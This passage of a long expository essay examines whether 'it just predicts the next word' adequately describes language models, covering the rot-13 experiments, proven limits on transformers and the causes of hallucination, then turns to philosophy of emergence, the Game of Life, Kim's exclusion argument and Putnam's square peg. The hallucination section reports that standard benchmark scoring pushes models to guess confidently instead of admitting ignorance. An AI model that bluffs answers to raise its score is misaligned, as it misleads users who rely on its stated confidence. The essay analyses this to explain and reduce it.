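The picture of a man with a rulebook also understates the size of the computation. Producing one token with GPT-3 takes roughly 350 billion additions and multiplications, about two for each parameter. A man doing one per second would need about 11,000 years per token. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such an arrangement could understand.

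Searle stipulated that the program in his Chinese room answered as well as a person would, and he still denied that it understood anything. If he was right, a chatbot could prove theorems and fix crashes without understanding anything, so his argument can't support a prediction that chatbots will fail at some task. Bender and Koller did make such a prediction with their octopus story.

### Careful words and careless ones

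Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who has also worked at Google DeepMind, wrote *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) to advise people on the words they use for these models. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, the user has really asked which words are likely to come next in the sort of text people write. The model can answer that without believing anything about Armstrong in the full sense, which would include being able to check a belief against the world. Shanahan meant this to apply to the language model on its own, and was more willing to use words like "believes" for a larger system with cameras or other ways of finding things out.

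Many readers took him to mean that models are nothing more than next-word predictors. In a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he rejected that reading and said he didn't hold the reductionist position. He was writing about how people use certain words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and not about what the models fundamentally are.

Tyler Austin Harper was less cautious in his June 2025 Atlantic article, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. *ai and the man behind the curtain*, a blog post, quotes his description of language models as "impressive probability gadgets" and calls the idea an oversimplification that still gets at the heart of the matter. Before Piper's reply, The Argument quotes Harper's conclusion that the models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything at all. Describing the models as probability gadgets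 doesn't by itself justify "do not" or "cannot", though a theory of understanding such as Searle's might, and "will not" is a forecast about systems that nobody had yet built.

Other writers appeal to how well people understand the machinery. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* objects to a journalist's statement that language models are black boxes, and points out that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a complete, working language model in 200 lines of Python. By its account, commercial models differ from his only in "scale and efficiency". The 200 lines show that engineers understand how to build and run a model, but not that they know what a large network has learned. And if scale and efficiency are the only differences, someone could know every line of Karpathy's program and still be unable to say whether a bigger version would find the bug in Piper's game.

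Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also want people to stop thinking of the models as intelligent agents, but they argue from a high-level description rather than from small parts. They group the models with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. This description competes with "intelligent agent" more directly than "predicts tokens" does, because it and "intelligent agent" both describe what sort of thing a chatbot is to the people who use it.

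### A cipher that ought to be easy

The best evidence for the low-level view comes from researchers who used it to make a specific prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes to expect from a system trained to predict internet text. They reasoned that it should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when people often do the task online, even if unlikely answers and rare tasks are no harder in themselves. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

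One task was to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". An ordinary decoding program does equally well whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the original text was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. The probability of a message, given the cipher text, is

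P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every message except the correct one, so it makes no difference how common the message is. An imperfect decoder leaves several candidates open. Suppose, with invented odds, that it is decoding the word after "She pointed at the distant" and the letters favour the correct word, "stag", over "star" by 10 to 1. If "star" is 50 times likelier than "stag" in that position, the final odds are 5 to 1 for "star", and the decoder picks the wrong word. Favouring the more common message is useful when the input really is unclear, as with a question full of spelling mistakes.

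How common a task was also affected GPT-4's performance. It did much better at rot-13, which people use online to hide film spoilers, than at rarely used shifts of other sizes. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with unfamiliar numbers.

To get these results, the researchers had to turn "it predicts the next token" into a testable claim about the probability of the correct answer, which they could vary. Their results are a reason to check a model's work most carefully when the correct answer is surprising. They aren't evidence that the model does no reasoning, since people can reason and still misread a word as the one they expected.

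In 2024 the same group repeated the tests on an early version of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the likeliest. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. The effect of probability therefore persisted despite a large change in training, as the low-level account would suggest. But o1 did almost as well on the unlikely messages as GPT-4 had done on the likely ones. GPT-4's 13% on the unlikely messages was therefore not a limit for next-word predictors, since o1 exceeded it within about a year.

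A model that can run code can write a short program to do the shifting instead of decoding the message token by token. The program works equally well on likely and unlikely messages. The model can still write the program incorrectly, but rot-13 programs are very common.

### What one pass through the network cannot compute

Mathematicians have proved limits on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. These limits are much firmer than anything that follows from "it predicts the next word", because the proofs start from the network's structure.

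A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process every position in the text at once, but the number of layers is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so a longer problem doesn't get more sequential steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The components may include gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real networks do.

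Adding and multiplying whole numbers are both in TC⁰, but tracking five cups in a shell game probably isn't. The problem is to work out where each cup ends up after a long list of moves. The obvious method is to carry out the moves in order, which takes more steps for a longer list. Most computer scientists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no setting of the parameters, and so no amount of training data, would let a transformer of fixed size answer correctly in one pass for every list.

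The limit changes if the model can write down intermediate steps. After each move it can write out the new order of the cups, so the next pass only has to read that order and apply one more move. The number of passes then grows with the list. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for problems like the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way, a class known as P.

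A network that cannot follow arbitrarily many shuffles in one pass can do so when it generates text in the usual way, by running repeatedly on its own output. The bound on a single pass is still useful because it predicts that a model told to answer immediately should have trouble with long chains of dependent steps, and that it should do better if allowed to write out its working. The bound doesn't specify at what length the trouble will start, because it is a result about inputs that grow without limit.

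The positive result shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. A model can also make a mistake in step 40 and carry it through to the end. People can measure and improve a model's reliability, but the proof gives no figure for it.

### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation for confident false statements. Part of it concerns pre-training. They compare writing a correct answer with an apparently easier task, looking at a proposed answer and saying whether it is valid. A model that generates answers can also serve as a judge of them, by checking whether it gives a proposed answer a high enough probability. If the judge is often wrong, the writer must be too. Their result is approximately

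error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

with some correction terms that are small under the conditions they consider. The judging test contains valid and invalid answers in equal numbers.

Judging whether an answer is correct is easy for spelling, because correct spellings follow patterns and occur many times, but hard for the birthdays of obscure people. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model can't work out a birthday that wasn't in its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how much is missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur only once, a model after pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. When they asked one well-known model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong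 dates in three attempts.

The explanation based on patterns and repetition is more informative than Bender's remark about chance. "It outputs likely words" is true both when the model spells a common word and when it invents a birthday. The added detail distinguishes the two cases, so users can see where to expect errors.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

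They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

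Kalai and colleagues say that language models need not hallucinate, though people sometimes cite their work as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else would never make anything up. Their pre-training result applies to models that closely imitate the distribution of text and have to commit to an answer. Producing one token at a time does not determine whether a system meets either condition.

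### Predicted errors and predicted ceilings

Some critics have concluded from errors like these that there are things language models can never do. Bender and Koller made an unusually clear claim of this kind in 2020. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and it failed to continue correctly. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, not just GPT-2.

OpenAI published results for GPT-3 the same year, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had only been pre-trained on text. Given some worked examples, the largest version got every two-digit addition in the test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Fewer than 1% of the three-digit additions appeared in its training data in the forms the researchers searched for, so it can't have been looking up most of the answers. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit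 additions, so it was unreliable at addition, but the claimed limit was still wrong.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* relied on experiments as well as theory when it denied that models understood language. In a well-known study of this kind, Niven and Kao (2019) examined why BERT, a Google model, scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, close to the result for untrained people. They found that BERT was using incidental cues, such as whether an answer contained the word "not". When they rebalanced the questions so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. This was strong evidence about BERT, but the experiment alone couldn't establish the broader conclusion of Bender, Gebru and colleagues that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems of this general type.

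Later results are evidence against a low limit on what language models can do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, and their proofs require many interdependent steps. Piper's experience with Claude is only an anecdote, but one success is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do a task.

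Margaret Mitchell, another of the 2021 paper's authors, also narrowed the phrase's scope in a 2026 blog post. She distinguished AI systems as a whole from the language models inside them, and said that the systems don't count as stochastic parrots. On that view, a system could do things that the phrase would lead people not to expect.

Some people still defend the stochastic parrot metaphor without claiming a limit on what the models can do. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, calls it close to perfect as a two-word description and also says the models are plainly useful to millions of people. Its explanation of how the models work is less convincing. It describes a "statistical word ledger" that the model updates after a wrong guess and uses to generate text. A trained network has only parameters, and nobody can tell from the training procedure alone whether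 those parameters store word counts or a method for adding numbers. The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on the ledger, is that chatbots harm education because they work well enough to let students avoid the effort that learning requires.

Gyges wants to abandon the metaphor for much the same reason. Students using chatbots to write their essays would not be a problem if the essays were always bad. Gyges's more serious example is the Chinese government's use of minority-language models for surveillance. Someone who concludes from "it just predicts the next word" that such a system can't work has no reason to try to stop it.

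## Whether large-scale facts follow from small-scale ones

Anderson's essay left open why nobody can work out the large-scale world from its basic laws. People may not be clever enough, or some large-scale facts may not follow from those laws at all. Philosophers had been arguing about this since the 1840s, mostly using examples from chemistry.

### Mill and Broad on chemistry

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished causes whose effects add up from causes whose effects don't. If one force pushes an object north while another pushes it east, the object ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Anyone who knows what each force does alone can therefore predict what they do together. Mill thought chemical combination was different. He found no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen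 in water, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. He called laws that take effect only when causes combine in this way "heteropathic". A tongue consists of gelatine and similar substances, but Mill thought that nobody could predict from the properties of those substances that a tongue can taste.

A whole always weighs as much as its parts combined, even in living bodies, and he expected chemists to find more laws connecting compounds with their elements. He also thought that the complicated facts of life might follow from a few simple laws of life, but that those laws would never follow from the laws of a living body's ingredients.

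The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, made the claim more exact. Biologists of his time were divided between vitalists, some of whom explained life by an extra ingredient called an entelechy, and mechanists, who thought that the behaviour of a living body could be deduced from the chemistry of its parts. Broad dismissed entelechies, remarking that nobody can move one from a living man into a corpse. He described a third possibility, in which the parts and their arrangement completely determine the whole's behaviour, but nobody could deduce that behaviour from them.

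Broad calls a property of a whole emergent if every whole with the same kinds of parts in the same arrangement has it, but it "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other wholes.

A clock has no emergent behaviour in this sense. Someone who had never seen one could predict what it would do from a description of its construction and general rules about springs and wheels. Silver chloride seemed different to Broad because, as far as he knew, chemists could discover its properties only by studying samples of it. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" that could do any calculation and could see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. The archangel could predict the properties of silver chloride without observing a sample if the mechanists were right about chemistry, but not if those properties were emergent.

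Broad also pointed out that even the prediction about the clock needs more than facts about the parts. If two taps each deliver a known amount of water alone, it doesn't follow logically that together they will deliver the sum. The taps may share a pipe, or one may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when the water mixes. Every such prediction relies on a law of composition, a rule learned from other cases about how parts behave together. Whether a large-scale fact "follows from the parts" therefore depends on which laws the deduction may use.

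Whether large-scale facts follow from small-scale ones also depends on what counts as a property of a part. One could say that silver always had the hidden property of forming a compound with the features of silver chloride when it meets chlorine. Broad thought it made little practical difference whether people put it this way. Later critics used the idea to object to emergence, arguing that the parts already have every power the whole is supposed to add. But counting such hidden properties makes the deduction trivial, since nobody could find out about silver's without first examining silver chloride.

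### What quantum mechanics changed

Broad qualified his claim with "so far as we know" and admitted that he had no conclusive example of emergence. His best candidate, chemistry, looked much weaker within two years. Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the theory to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. The same equation covers single atoms and molecules, so it is the kind of general law of composition that Broad thought chemistry lacked.

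The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that this ended British emergentism, the school to which Mill and Broad belonged. He wrote that "advances in science, not philosophical criticism" brought about its fall (quoted in ISSS's *British Emergentism, Rise and Fall*). Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history and offer evidence that philosophical criticism did matter. Whichever side is right about why philosophers abandoned the view, silver chloride is no longer a good example.

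Some of the debate is still about chemistry. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes the long-standing problem that a molecule's structure cannot be strictly derived from quantum mechanics. The theory starts from an expression for a system's energy, called the Hamiltonian, and two compounds with the same atoms in different structures have the same Hamiltonian. Broad happened to mention such a pair, acetone and propionaldehyde, which both contain three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen but behave quite differently. In practice, chemists usually supply the positions of the atomic nuclei themselves and then calculate what the electrons do.

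This is a real gap in the derivation of chemistry from physics, but it differs from the one Broad described. His archangel could see how the atoms were arranged and still could not predict how the compound would behave, whereas a chemist who supplies the arrangement can now predict a good deal.

Broad had another example, which quantum mechanics did not refute. He thought that even if chemistry were completely mechanistic, the archangel couldn't predict the smell of ammonia. It could work out the molecule's structure and the changes the gas would cause in the nose and nerves. But it wouldn't know that a smell accompanied those changes, or what the smell was like, unless somebody told it or it had smelled ammonia itself. Conscious experience is now the most common example of something that might not follow from physical facts.

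### Strong and weak emergence defined

Modern philosophers use "strong emergence" for roughly what Broad had in mind. David Chalmers (2006) calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a small-scale domain, but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about that domain. According to a passage that the blogger brontosaurusrex (2020) reposts in *Two concepts of emergence*, if something doesn't follow from the exact distribution of particles and fields together with the laws of physics, then those laws are incomplete, and further fundamental laws are needed to account for it.

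The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes weak from strong emergence by two kinds of necessity. If a copy of the world had every particle in the same place and the same laws of physics, but no other laws, it would have to share every weakly emergent fact. For example, a copy of a tornado's air and dust, moving in the same way, is a tornado. But if smells are strongly emergent, the copy of the world might contain noses and ammonia but no smell, because it would lack the law connecting nerve activity with smells.

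McLaughlin thought there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for forces or laws that appear only in complicated wholes. Such forces wouldn't contradict physics, since its basic equations take whatever forces exist as inputs. But they would move particles in ways that the known forces don't, and nobody has detected this. The lack of evidence counts less against a version in which experiences are strongly emergent but have no effects, because no measurement of particles could reveal them. An awkward consequence of that version is that the smell of ammonia plays no part in causing people to say that ammonia smells.

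Weak emergence is compatible with the idea that physical facts fix everything else. The passage that brontosaurusrex reposts calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are "unexpected" given the small-scale principles, so whether a phenomenon qualifies depends on what the observer expects. The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a stricter definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997), where a large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale facts and rules, but only by simulation. Simulation here means calculating what every part does at each step.

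### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells change together, according to these rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
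- Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

The diagram shows a glider, a pattern of five live cells, through four generations. A # is a live cell and a dot is a dead one. The rest of the grid is empty.

```
start      1          2          3          4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
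. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the live cell in the top row has only one live neighbour, so it dies, and so does the one at the left end of the third row. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours each and become live. They are the one at the left end of the second row and the one just below the middle of the row of three. The other three live cells survive. In every later step, too, two cells die and two become live:

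| Step | Cells that die (row, column) | Cells that become live |
|---|---|---|
| Start to 1 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | (2, 1) and (4, 2) |
| 1 to 2 | (2, 1) and (3, 2) | (3, 1) and (4, 3) |
| 2 to 3 | (2, 3) and (3, 1) | (2, 2) and (3, 4) |
| 3 to 4 | (2, 2) and (3, 3) | (2, 3) and (4, 4) |

After four generations, the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one further right. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so if the rest of the grid is empty, the glider will keep moving forever, one cell diagonally every four generations.

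The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement. Cells stay in place and switch on or off according to their neighbours. But the glider's movement follows necessarily from the rules alone. A person could know the three rules for years without suspecting that they produce moving patterns.

### Derivable but not foreseeable

Anyone who has calculated four generations of the glider can predict that after 400 generations it will be 100 cells further down and 100 further right, without calculating the other 396. Its position after 400 generations is therefore hardly emergent by Bedau's definition.

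Most patterns don't allow such a shortcut. A different arrangement of five live cells, the R-pentomino, looks no more complicated than a glider:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R-pentomino, a five-cell starting shape in Conway's Game of Life, grows into a large, changing pattern that takes 1,103 generations to settle down. By then it has sent out six gliders and left behind small patterns that either stay still or repeat. None of this is obvious from the starting shape, and people discovered it by running the rules.

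Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, calls this computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run its rules step by step. Finding the result after a thousand steps takes about a thousand steps of work. This is different from the difficulty of forecasting the weather, where small measurement errors grow until they spoil the forecast. In the Game of Life, the starting pattern is known exactly and determines the result, but nobody can find that result much faster than by running the game.

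The word "general" matters in this definition because a single pattern can have its own shortcut. Anyone can now give the R-pentomino's number from memory, but nobody has a quick method that works for patterns that haven't been run. Some questions have no general method at all, even a slow one. Mathematicians have shown that patterns in the Game of Life can imitate any computer, so no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Running the rules will give the answer if the pattern dies, but if it is still going after a million generations, the answer may remain unknown. Even so, nobody concludes that the game has hidden extra rules.

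Wolfram adds that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", simple features that people can predict without following every detail. The glider is an example. In his view, brains survive by finding such pockets in the world, and science progresses by finding more of them.

A fact isn't worth calling emergent just because it is hard to derive. The exact positions of all the live cells in the R-pentomino's 700th generation can be found only by simulation, but most of them form no recognisable pattern. Nora Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore adds to Bedau's definition the condition that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts can capture them. "A glider heading down and right" is such a description. How informative a short description is remains a separate question from whether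 the large-scale fact follows from the parts.

Some writers treat practical failures of prediction as evidence for strong emergence. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, reports that a model built from the small-scale rules of the Game of Life failed to predict large-scale properties of the game. Large-scale models could predict these properties, but only after he had fitted the models to simulation results.

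A short calculation shows how a model based on the correct rules can go wrong. Suppose that a fraction p of the cells is live and that the live cells are scattered at random. A cell will be live in the next generation if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is live already and has exactly two. The expected fraction of live cells is then

p′ = 56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶

In the formula, 56 and 28 are the number of ways to choose three and two neighbours out of eight. If the formula is applied repeatedly to a grid that starts half full, the fraction settles at about 37%. In the actual game, random starting patterns thin out to about 3%.

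The formula fails because it leaves out how the cells are arranged. It uses the right rules but assumes that live cells stay scattered at random, while in the game they quickly form clusters. Anyone who tracks the arrangement and runs the rules gets the correct answer every time, so this is not strong emergence as Chalmers defines it.

### Kim's exclusion argument

If the rules for single cells are enough to produce everything that happens on the grid, it is hard to see what a glider contributes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this problem for minds in the 1990s. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and applied to the thirsty man who reaches for a glass of water, his argument runs like this:

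1. Thirst depends on the state of the man's nerve cells. He can't be thirsty without being in some such state, and the state guarantees the thirst.
2. Thirst is real.
3. Thirst has effects, such as making him reach for the glass.
4. Thirst is not the same thing as the state of his nerve cells.
5. Every small-scale physical effect has a small-scale physical cause that is enough to produce it.
6. The movement of his arm consists of small-scale physical effects, so the state of his nerve cells was enough to cause it.
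7. The movement therefore had two separate and sufficient causes, like a window hit by two stones at the same moment.

Two stones may occasionally hit a window together, but Kim found it incredible that every action should have two causes in this way. He concluded that premise 4 is false, and that thirst is therefore itself a state of the nerve cells.

Strong emergentists usually reject premise 5 and say that some physical effects need large-scale causes as well as small-scale ones. They have to explain why no experiment has found such an effect. Epiphenomenalists reject premise 3 and accept that thirst never makes anyone drink, which few people can believe.

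Defenders of weak emergence keep all five premises and argue that the two causes in step 7 don't compete. One way to argue this is to distinguish kinds of event from particular events. Thirst in general isn't any one pattern of nerve activity, since the pattern can differ between people, and perhaps between species. But this man's thirst on this occasion may be the same event as the activity of his nerve cells, just as a patch of scarlet is also a patch of red. Only particular events cause anything, so his arm movement had one cause, which people can describe in two ways.

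A related reply is that thirst has some of the causal powers of the nerve activity underneath it and no others. On this view, when thirst makes the man reach out, it does so through a power that the nerve activity also has. Only one power is at work, so the movement is not caused twice.

Other philosophers look at what the effect depended on. If a few of the man's nerve cells had fired slightly differently, he would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass, but he probably wouldn't have reached for it if he hadn't been thirsty. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the scarlet colour is enough to cause the peck, but it would be misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one.

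This last reply is convincing as an account of what makes a good explanation, but less so as an answer to Kim, who wanted to know what actually causes the movement. A critic can accept everything about the pigeon and still insist that only the particles cause the movement. The reply about particular events answers Kim more directly, but it concedes much of what he wanted, because anyone who gives it must accept that this man's thirst, on this occasion, is nothing beyond the activity of his nerve cells.

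The same problem arises in the Game of Life. A glider that runs into a small block of live cells can destroy it. The rules account for every cell that died, and the block would have survived if the glider had missed. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* uses such grids to explain how wholes can act on their parts if emergence is only weak. The glider cannot break the rules or add to them, so saying that it destroyed the block is a shorter way of describing what the cells did.

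### Does the word "emergent" explain anything?

A reductionist can object that the word "emergence" explains nothing, without making any argument about causes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in August 2007 in *The Futility of Emergence*. He accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a detailed model follows. Chemistry, for example, emerges from interactions between atoms, which quantum theory describes exactly. He objects to people who say "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as if that explained intelligence. He says they can't predict anything new, but they no longer feel curious.

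He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see what is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing," and he thinks readers learn the same amount about how intelligence behaves from either sentence. He says replacing "emergent" with "magical" makes no difference either.

Yudkowsky also points out that the usual definition of "emergence", behaviour that arises from the interaction of many simpler elements, fits everything larger than a quark. So the word, like "a collection of cells", doesn't distinguish a human from a hydra.

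*The Reality of Emergence*, DragonGod's reply to *The Futility of Emergence* on the online forum LessWrong, compares "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a procedure that solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. "Quicksort is a recursive algorithm" doesn't explain how to write quicksort, a method of sorting lists, but it narrows the possibilities more than "quicksort is an algorithm" does. In the same way, DragonGod argues, "consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" predicts that single neurons aren't conscious to any degree, which could turn out to be false. Consciousness wouldn't be emergent in a hive mind whose members were all conscious.

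This shows that the word "emergent" can have some content, but not much. As a reader commented under the post, a brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons do, so on a simple reading of DragonGod's definition, weighing more than a kilogram is as emergent as being able to appreciate Mozart. DragonGod might answer that neurons have some weight but no appreciation of Mozart at all. But then people would learn from the definition only that brains can do something neurons can't, which they already knew. "Recursive" is more useful because it describes how the procedure works.

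Another comment quotes Yudkowsky's complaint from 2009 that everyone who defended the word "emergent" told him it had a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. The definitions of Broad, Bedau and DragonGod support his complaint. Readers can't tell what deleting "emergent" from the sentence about intelligence removes unless they know which meaning the writer intended. If it was Bedau's, the deletion removes a substantial claim, that nobody could derive human intelligence from the neurons except by simulating them. This may well be false, since neuroscientists might find shortcuts. If it was Broad's, the deletion removes the much bolder claim that even a perfect simulation of the neurons' known laws would not be enough.

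Yudkowsky's test is therefore good for identifying careless uses of the word "emergent", and it doesn't undermine the glider example. The diagram and the rules explain how the glider moves, and calling the movement emergent adds nothing to that explanation.

### What the hydra argument needs

The hydra comparison holds even if emergence is only weak. Broad's archangel could then use complete micro-descriptions of a hydra and a human to calculate what each would do, including which could learn long division. It could not do this from the words "a collection of cells following the laws of chemistry", because they leave out how the cells are arranged. The formula that predicted 37% live cells had the same problem, since it used the right laws but left out the arrangement.

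The argument does not require even weak emergence. If biologists found a simple formula for calculating mathematical ability from a wiring diagram of the brain, the ability would no longer count as weakly emergent, but the description "a collection of cells" would tell us no more about that ability than it does now.

A reductionist can therefore accept every step. If Kim is right, for example, a person's ability to do mathematics is identical to some state of their neurons. The ability would still exist, and nobody could infer it just from being told that the person has neurons. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to the argument either, because no step in the argument contains the word "emergent" or is offered as an explanation of how anyone does mathematics.

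The archangel's method is ordinary practice for neural networks. A network's full set of parameters is stored in a computer file, and running the network carries out the simulation that Bedau's definition calls for. An engineer can find out this way whether the network can do a particular task, but not how it does it.

People who defend language models with the hydra comparison would weaken their own case by relying on strong emergence. Broad thought that the special laws connecting one level with the next could be discovered only by examining examples of the higher level. If understanding appeared in living brains because of such a law, the law might not apply to computer chips, however similar their arrangement. Someone who believes that consciousness is strongly emergent in brains can therefore accept the whole hydra argument and deny, without contradiction, that any network is conscious.

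## Whether a coarser description can tell more than a finer one

Even if every large-scale fact follows from the small-scale ones, people may still learn more from a large-scale description. Such descriptions usually involve coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states together and ignoring their differences. For example, a room can be at 20°C with its air molecules in any of an enormous number of arrangements. Anyone who knew the position and speed of every molecule could calculate the temperature, but nobody could work backwards from the temperature to the molecules. Some philosophers have argued that the coarser description often explains more despite this loss of detail, and a theory of causation from 2013 implies that it can even carry more information, measured in bits.

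### Putnam's square peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in 1973 why a square peg goes through one hole in a board and not another. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) discusses a version in which the board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. The peg is a cube 15/16 of an inch on each side. It fits through the square hole but not the round one, because each face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner.

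In principle, a physicist could describe every particle in the peg and the board and deduce the same result. Putnam thought this would be a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all, because it would bury the few relevant facts under a mass of irrelevant ones. Only the rigidity, shapes and sizes of the peg and board matter. The geometrical explanation also covers pegs made of steel or ice, while the list of particles covers only one peg. Putnam considered the more general explanation objectively better because scientists look for laws.

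Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, replied that this doesn't refute reductionism. A reductionist needs the result to be deducible from physics, even if the deduction isn't illuminating. Lugg also pointed out that nobody can deduce the peg's behaviour from the laws of particle physics without also knowing how the particles are arranged. Similarly, the pressure of a gas depends on its container as well as on the laws governing its molecules.

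Sober thinks that Putnam confused explaining too much with not explaining. The colour of the peg really is irrelevant, but the particles aren't, because they are what makes the peg rigid. Whether people want the general explanation or the detailed one is, in his view, a matter of taste. He gives an example in which the details are valuable. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two harmful substances, and that one is more dangerous than the other. With invented numbers, if half of smokers inhale a substance that gives them a 20% chance of lung cancer and the other half inhale one that gives them a 5% chance, then the risk for smokers in general is

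0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

The figure of 12.5% is correct, but it is wrong for every individual smoker whose brand is known.

A coarse description loses nothing, for the purpose of a particular question, if the details it omits make no further difference to the answer. Once an observer knows the peg's shape, size and rigidity, learning where its atoms are doesn't change the prediction. In the cigarette example, learning which substance a smoker inhales does change the prediction, even for someone who already has the coarse facts. Researchers can test for this difference.

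### Multiple realisability

Wood, steel and ice can all make a rigid square peg. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for cases like this, where different small-scale arrangements can produce the same large-scale property. Putnam applied the idea to minds in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued that if several kinds of physical state can produce a mental state such as pain, then pain can't be identical to any one of those kinds. The argument drew on an analogy with computers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the "copy" command, which runs on many sorts of hardware, so copying can't be identified with any single physical process. The Stanford entry also describes a more radical possibility, that one brain produces the same mental state in different ways at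 different times.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science except physics in his 1974 paper "Special Sciences". One of his examples was money. People have paid with shells, coins, banknotes and signed cheques, which share no physical property that would explain why they all count as payment. Economists can still state laws about money, such as Gresham's law, which implies that if two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people will hoard that one and spend the other.

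Sober describes how a reductionist might try to derive such a law. Let P and Q be the large-scale properties that the law connects, and let A₁ to Aₙ be all the physical arrangements that produce P, and B₁ to Bₙ all those that produce Q.

1. Physical laws say that A₁ leads to B₁, A₂ leads to B₂, and so on.
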